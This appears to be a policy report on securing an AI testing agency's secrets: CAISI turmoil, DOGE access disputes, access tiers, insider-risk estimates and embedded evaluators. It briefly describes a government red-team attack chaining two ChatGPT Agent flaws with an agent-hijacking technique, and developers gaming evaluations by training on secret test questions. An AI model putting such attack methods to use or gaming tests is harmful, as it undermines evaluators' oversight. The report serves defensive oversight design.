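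CAISI has struggled to keep a leader since Trump returned to office. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025). Fall resigned in July 2026 after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*) that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. It still had not named one in November, and Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent institute, was acting director. Khanna asked the department to justify the departures of Burns and Fall, the halt to publication, and the removal of a web page about testing agreements with developers.

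The centre has also moved closer to the White House. The administration planned to have three of the centre's senior officials report to Kratsios and Cairncross at the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed a report by The Information. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. ABC News, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees will alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money.

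Transformer found some support for the second view. The centre had little effect on the decisions to restrict Anthropic's models and then OpenAI's, so its independence from the White House had partly meant that the White House ignored it. But the move would also weaken the channels described above. The Commerce Department's inspector general can investigate a Commerce manager who hides a test result, but the White House has no inspector general. One bill would make the centre permanent and so harder to abolish, but it would not by itself stop a president from choosing a compliant director.

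CISA, another agency responsible for the classified tests, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Those people would know the normal procedure and could say when a minister or director was departing from it.

### Access around the normal checks

Political leaders can also let people in. On the day he took office, Trump ordered immediate interim Top Secret clearances, for up to six months, for people on a list from the White House counsel, citing a backlog in vetting. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk led in practice until May 2025, then sought access to computer systems across government. Trump's order on DOGE gave it a mandate to modernise technology and called for "full and prompt access" to unclassified records. Outdated systems and wasted money were real problems,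 and a team that waited months for each agency's permission would have achieved little.

Some officials who applied the usual rules suffered for it. In February 2025 the administration put two security chiefs at the foreign aid agency USAID on leave after they refused to let DOGE staff into restricted areas, the Associated Press reported. A DOGE spokeswoman said nobody had seen classified material without the proper clearance.

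The most detailed allegation came from Daniel Berulis, an IT specialist at the National Labor Relations Board, a regulator that handles disputes between employers and unions. In April 2025 he sent a sworn declaration to the Senate Intelligence Committee and the Office of Special Counsel. He said that in March DOGE staff had demanded accounts with the highest level of access, and that his managers had told the IT team not to log what the DOGE staff did. He said he then saw roughly 10 gigabytes of data leave the network, found monitoring tools switched off, and noticed login attempts from a Russian address using the correct password for a newly created account. The system blocked those attempts because of their location.

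The labour board's spokesman denied all this, telling NPR that DOGE had neither requested nor received access to its systems and that an internal investigation had found no breach. Berulis's evidence, if accurate, shows that something unusual happened on the network, but he did not see who moved the data or establish what it contained. A Russian IP address is also weak evidence of a Russian attacker, because someone elsewhere could have used it. Complete logs might have settled much of the argument, but one of Berulis's complaints was that the logs were incomplete.

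In a similar case, the Social Security Administration's chief data officer, Charles Borges, alleged in August 2025 that DOGE staff had copied records on more than 300 million people to a poorly supervised cloud server. The agency said it knew of no compromise of that data. In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected its earlier statements to a court and disclosed that DOGE staff had shared some agency data through an outside server that the agency had not approved. The agency could not establish exactly what they had shared. This incident was separate from the one Borges described and did not prove his claim.

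While Musk's team was seeking access to regulators' files, he owned xAI, a frontier AI developer, and the labour board had open cases against his other companies. No public evidence shows that he received a competitor's secrets. The White House said in February 2025 that he would stand aside if he came across a conflict of interest, which left him largely to decide what counted as one. Fourteen months later, if press accounts are right, it did not give Burns the same chance to stand aside from conflicts.

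## How should an agency that holds frontier AI secrets protect itself from its own staff?

An agency can avoid some of these disputes by deciding who may see what before anyone powerful asks for access. A hypothetical agency might have 150 staff, oversee five frontier developers, have a legal right to test their models, and be able to get security clearances for its people. It would be about the size of the EU's AI Office, which had more than 140 staff in 2026, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

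### Four tiers of information

The agency could sort its information by how much harm a leak would do and how long that harm would last. The staff numbers in this design are invented.

| Tier | Contents | Who needs it | Checks | Where it stays | When staff delete it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Published methods, guidance, public filings | All 150 | Identity, criminal record | Ordinary office network | Under normal records rules |
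| Case | Unannounced test results, incident reports, release dates, draft decisions | About 60, each assigned to one or two developers | Adds credit history, shareholdings and any job talks with developers | Closed network, with a separate encryption key for each developer | Raw data one year after the case ends |
| Restricted | Secret test questions, unfixed weaknesses, notes on security plans | 20 | Adds a clearance, a review of foreign contacts and continuous vetting | A room without phones or internet access | Weaknesses once fixed, notes when the review ends, questions when replaced |
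| Not held | Model weights, training code, full security plans | Nobody keeps copies; pairs from the 20 inspect them | Same as restricted | The developer's premises | Nothing to delete |

Fifteen of the 20 people in the restricted tier would be testers and analysts, three for each developer. The others would be the head of testing, two people who write the secret questions and two who hold the encryption keys. The director would not be among them. A director has to know that a model failed a test for biological weapons, and how confident the testers are, but can act on that without reading the questions. To keep the tier small, the agency could publish the number of people in it every year and explain any increase.

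The count of people in the tier is accurate only if it includes everyone who can open the files. If the server administrators can read them too, the tier has more than 20 people, even if the administrators aren't on the list.

Deleting old records limits what a thief can take. An agency that reviews ten security plans a year and keeps its notes forever will have notes on 100 plans after a decade, whereas one that deletes them after a year will have notes on about ten. The agency has to delete the notes from its backups too. But managers could use a deletion rule to destroy an embarrassing test result, so the testers should sign their conclusions and send a copy to an outside inspector before anyone deletes the raw data.

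### How likely is a betrayal?

Suppose that each person has the same small chance, p, of committing a serious betrayal in any year, and that one person's conduct has no effect on another's. The chance of at least one betrayal among n people over t years is then:

1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

If p is 0.1%, the chance over ten years is about 78% for 150 people (1 − 0.999^1500) and about 18% for 20 people (1 − 0.999^200). These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured p for an AI agency and the answer depends heavily on it.

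| Yearly chance per person | At least one case in ten years, 150 people | At least one case in ten years, 20 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.15% | 0.02% |
| 0.01% | 14% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 78% | 18% |
| 1% | Almost 100% | 87% |

Known espionage cases support the top row. Herbig found 67 Americans who began spying or committing related offences between 1990 and 2015, or fewer than three a year, in a country where several million people held clearances. That is very roughly one in a million per year, though it leaves out everyone who was never caught. The rate was much higher at the American audit regulator, where three of roughly 800 staff gave secrets to KPMG within two years, or about 0.2% per person per year. But that regulator is in this report because it had a scandal, so its rate is bound to look high. A rate of 0.1% is therefore far too high for classic spying, but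 might be reasonable if "serious betrayal" includes taking secrets to a future employer.

The assumption that people act independently is also doubtful. The three KPMG sources were linked by friendship, and a hated director or a pay freeze could make many staff want to leave at once. Suppose half of all decades are calm, with a yearly rate of 0.02% per person, and half are troubled, with a rate of 0.18%. The average is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one case among 150 people in a decade falls from 78% to about 60%, while the chance of three or more rises from 19% to about 25%. An agency that finds one leaker should therefore check for others.

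Cutting the list from 150 people to 20 may also reduce the risk less than the table shows, because a foreign intelligence service could concentrate on the 20. If their individual risk rose to 0.75% a year, the agency's overall risk would return to 78%. The smaller group is still easier to protect, since an agency can vet and support 20 people far more carefully than 150.

### What each kind of access makes possible

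*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) presents an Access–Risk Matrix for outsiders who test closed models. The paper was written for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, after three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts in total, and Google supported the project. The matrix rates eight kinds of access against seven security risks and one outcome, the use of a model as a weapon. The table below gives the ratings most relevant to an agency.

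| Access | Theft of the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Stolen logins | Access left open too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model questions | Medium | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading its weights and internal workings | High | Medium | High | Medium | Not rated |
| Changing its weights or safety controls | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Training data | Not rated | Low | High | Medium | Not rated |
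| Evaluation data and results | Not rated | Medium | High | Medium | Not rated |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

"High" means the access is the main way to carry out the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means the access helps substantially, and "low" means it helps only indirectly. The ratings don't measure how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do, so adding them up wouldn't be meaningful. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and some of the threats are still hypothetical.

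Hurel and colleagues also left government regulators out of their study, so applying the matrix to officials takes some judgement. Officials mostly hold evaluation results, which Hurel and colleagues count among the least risky kinds of access overall but still rate as having a high risk of accidental exposure. That risk is greater for an agency with five developers' results, because one misdirected email could reveal who is ahead and whose safeguards are weakest. The matrix also has no row for an agency's unannounced decisions, which a trader would want, or for its full picture of a laboratory's physical security.

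By contrast, an evaluator working inside one company may be able to read weights and training data but knows little about the company's rivals. The company should therefore worry most about the evaluator copying this material, while the agency should worry about accidental disclosures, old accounts and comparisons between companies.

Most of the controls that Hurel and colleagues recommend would suit an agency. They include logins that expire automatically, systems that block exports, security screening, checklists for departing staff, and contracts that require evaluators to destroy data and report breaches. But Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for every technical control, because the evaluators work on the developer's systems. An agency that copies the developer's material to its own network has to build the technical controls itself.

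### Leaving the secrets with the developer

The agency could reduce the risk of leaks by leaving sensitive files with the developer. Its testers could query a model remotely on the developer's servers, or visit a secure room at the company to examine more sensitive material. They would take away only their conclusions and perhaps some notes that both sides had checked.

Testing through access that the developer controls has a good precedent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the American centre's testers received early access to ChatGPT Agent and later attacked the released product. They found two flaws that they first thought were useless to an attacker, but when they combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, the resulting attack worked about half the time. OpenAI's account mentions access to the product but no copy of the weights, though the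 testers still left with dangerous secret knowledge of how to attack the product.

Model weights are the clearest example of material that an agency should leave with the developer. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) says that a developer would need a network with no outside connections, shielded equipment, and a physical limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights to protect them against the most capable states. If the weights took up one terabyte and the limit were one megabit per second, copying them out would take about 93 days. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) estimates that developers will need at least five years and government help to reach this level of security. An agency of 150 people is unlikely to reach it sooner.

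Testing on the developer's computers creates the reverse problem, because the developer may see the agency's secret questions and train the model on them. The agency can save its most valuable questions for a final round and replace them afterwards. It could also run tests in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can hide the questions from the developer and the weights from the agency. Both sides would have to trust the hardware, and these environments may not yet be practical for every test of a very large model.

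### Evaluators who work inside a company

Developers have begun to try a version of this arrangement with private organisations. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company computers, office space and internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions of material such as customer data and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. METR was the only evaluator at the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

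OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November, including METR and Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly act against their developers' intentions. Apollo would have a team of six inside the company for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

The companies worry, as the audit regulator should have, that someone will take secrets to another employer. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that they were discussing having staff observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. By November METR had agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the bar could only work if it applied to individuals and METR kept its two teams apart.

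A government inspector embedded in a company would need similar rules, except that the company should not be able to listen to every conversation, because an engineer will not report a hidden danger in front of a manager. The agency could let the company record which files inspectors open but keep interviews private. It should also rotate inspectors between companies, with a gap between postings long enough for the information they remember to go out of date. Otherwise, inspectors may spend years at one company, become friends with its staff and hope for a well-paid job there.

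Commercial ties can compromise an evaluator even if no secret leaks. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, although the two companies already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that evaluators should not have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Anthropic accepts part of this principle in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

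### What can an agency borrow from proposals for companies?

Most proposals on AI personnel security are written for developers, who lack a government's legal powers. The most detailed, a draft by Thiergart and colleagues, sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Its "Private SF-86" is modelled on the American clearance questionnaire but relies on records a company can lawfully obtain. The company would repeat the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people cleared at the highest level could enter the most sensitive areas unescorted, and two authorised people would have to be present there at all times.

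Gekker and colleagues want governments to help companies vet staff more thoroughly. The experts they consulted put this among the ten most cost-effective measures for AI security, but not among the ten most important. (Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI laboratories, as the paper discloses.) *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) includes access to government vetting in a package of voluntary cooperation. Mitch, Malone and colleagues expect this package to achieve less security than any of the three compliance schemes they compare it with. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* also includes personnel security in a proposed national programme to protect AI systems.

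An American agency needs this help less, because it can already sponsor clearances. It also avoids a problem that Just Security describes for companies in California, where state law lets job applicants request certain background reports that outside investigators prepare. An applicant with a hidden handler could use the report to learn what the investigators had missed.

| Measure | Who proposes it for companies | Use for a public agency |
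|---|---|---|
| Stricter vetting for more sensitive jobs | Thiergart and colleagues; Just Security | Suitable, with official clearances in place of private checks |
| Fresh checks when someone's access changes | Gekker and colleagues; Thiergart and colleagues | Suitable, and cheap for 20 people |
| Recording what staff ask a model and what it answers | Just Security | Suitable, because a model can produce secret information that was never in a file |
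| Limits on second jobs and later employment | Thiergart and colleagues | Suitable, but should cover more of the staff |

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that developers report how they vet people for high-risk jobs and how often staff break security rules. An agency could report the same information about itself to its legislature or inspector general. The paper acknowledges that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate insider risk, and that foreign agents are particularly hard to catch.

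### Later jobs, shares and borrowed staff

Thiergart and colleagues would restrict second jobs from the third of their five levels up, but limit later employment only at the fifth, which covers the people who look after model weights. That makes sense for a company whose most valuable possession is its weights. An agency has to apply that limit at lower levels too, because the secrets leaked to KPMG were lists of planned inspections, which would belong in the case tier.

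Under American banking law, a senior examiner who has recently been responsible for a bank may not take a paid job there for one year after leaving the regulator. The imagined agency could apply a similar rule to its 20 restricted staff for all five developers, and to its 60 case staff for the developers they had examined. A year is probably long enough for test results and release dates to lose their value. Test questions can stay useful for longer, so the agency should replace any set that a departing tester knew. The ban should be in a statute, because California courts refuse to enforce most contracts that stop people from taking a new job.

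Paying people during the ban would be fair. If five of the 20 left each year and each received a year's salary of $200,000, the agency would pay $1 million a year. Some would take university posts, which the ban allows, and the agency could reduce their payments.

The ban on trading should cover all 150 staff, because a cleaner or a lawyer can overhear that a model has failed. It should apply to shares in developers, their main chip suppliers and their largest investors, and to bets on AI in prediction markets. Broad index funds would have to be exempt, since almost every pension holds shares in Google's parent company. New staff who come from a developer may own shares they cannot yet sell. They should not work on that developer's cases until they have sold them.

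A ban on shareholdings does little to stop an employee who lies about them. The Food and Drug Administration restricted its employees' shareholdings when Liang, who worked there, traded through his mother's account and others. An agency that holds AI secrets could ask brokers to send it statements directly and require staff to declare the accounts of people they live with. It would still miss trades made through a friend's account, but honest employees would at least know the rule.

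Secondments, in which another organisation lends the agency its staff, need the tightest limits. A researcher on loan from a developer still depends on that company for pay and promotion. The agency could let these researchers build testing software or train its staff, but keep them away from secret test questions and rivals' results. Secondments from universities raise fewer problems if the university does not depend on a developer for money or computing power.

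### The day a leak is found

The agency should write its plan before it needs one, and rehearse it every year with the developers. If someone publishes a secret test result, the first day might go as follows:

1. The security office copies the access logs to a system that its own administrators cannot change, and sends them to an outside investigator.
2. The key holders lock the affected files and end all open sessions, so that a second person cannot copy the rest.
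3. The agency tells the affected developer what has leaked and what else the same person could have taken. The developer can then fix weaknesses or change its defences.
4. Testers retire any exposed questions and switch to a reserve set.
5. A lawyer who does not report to the director considers whether whistleblower law protects the disclosure, before anyone searches employees' messages.

The outside investigator matters because the leaker could be the security chief, as in Estonia, or someone the director wants to protect. The fifth step can delay the search for a day or two, but the logs will still be there.

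The agency needs a different plan for a suspected mole. If an intelligence service warns that somebody is selling the agency's files, locking everything would alert the mole, who could then stop and destroy evidence. Investigators may want to leave the suspect in place, quietly move the most valuable material out of reach, and watch. Developers would then be relying on security plans that a foreign state might already have. A reasonable compromise is to tell one cleared person at each affected developer, who can change the defences under a pretext.

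### Would the experts stay away?

Strict security could leave the agency with staff who are trustworthy but lack the skills to test a model. Gekker and colleagues, who favour better vetting, warn that excessive restrictions slow research and put off the best candidates. Many candidates will not wait months for a clearance when an AI developer can hire them within a week.

The tiers help because 130 of the 150 staff would face fairly light restrictions, and a new tester could start on case files while waiting for clearance. But the strictest rules would fall on the 20 people who are hardest to replace. They would have to accept a background investigation, sell their shares and wait a year before joining a developer. Some of them will accept those terms only in return for more money or unusually interesting work.

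If the agency still cannot fill these posts, it would do better to narrow its work than to let unvetted people into the restricted tier. It could, for instance, run the biological weapons tests itself and hire a cleared laboratory for the cyber tests, but only if the laboratory follows the same rules.

### Would the agency depend on the developers?

An agency that holds few secrets has to trust the companies to show it the right things. Such access can be narrow, as it is for the evaluators embedded at OpenAI. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee it has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal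 Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Some information that evaluators obtain may never reach the public. Apollo can publish what it learned from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

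These restrictions come from OpenAI's control over access, and a copy of the weights would not remove them. The evaluators want to interview engineers and read internal messages, which they could not do with the weights alone. An agency needs the legal power to demand interviews, documents and tests on short notice, and to punish a developer that refuses. The AI Office has much of this power, so it needs to hold very little secret material. The American and British testing bodies mostly rely on agreements, but asking for a copy of the weights would not solve that problem, because a developer could refuse that request too.

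A company could still cheat by showing inspectors a safer model than the one it releases. Inspectors could compute a hash of the weights during the test, then return unannounced to check that the deployed model has the same hash. The agency could keep the hash for years without holding anything worth stealing. Inspectors would need technical skill and access to the company's servers to confirm that the file they checked was the one running.
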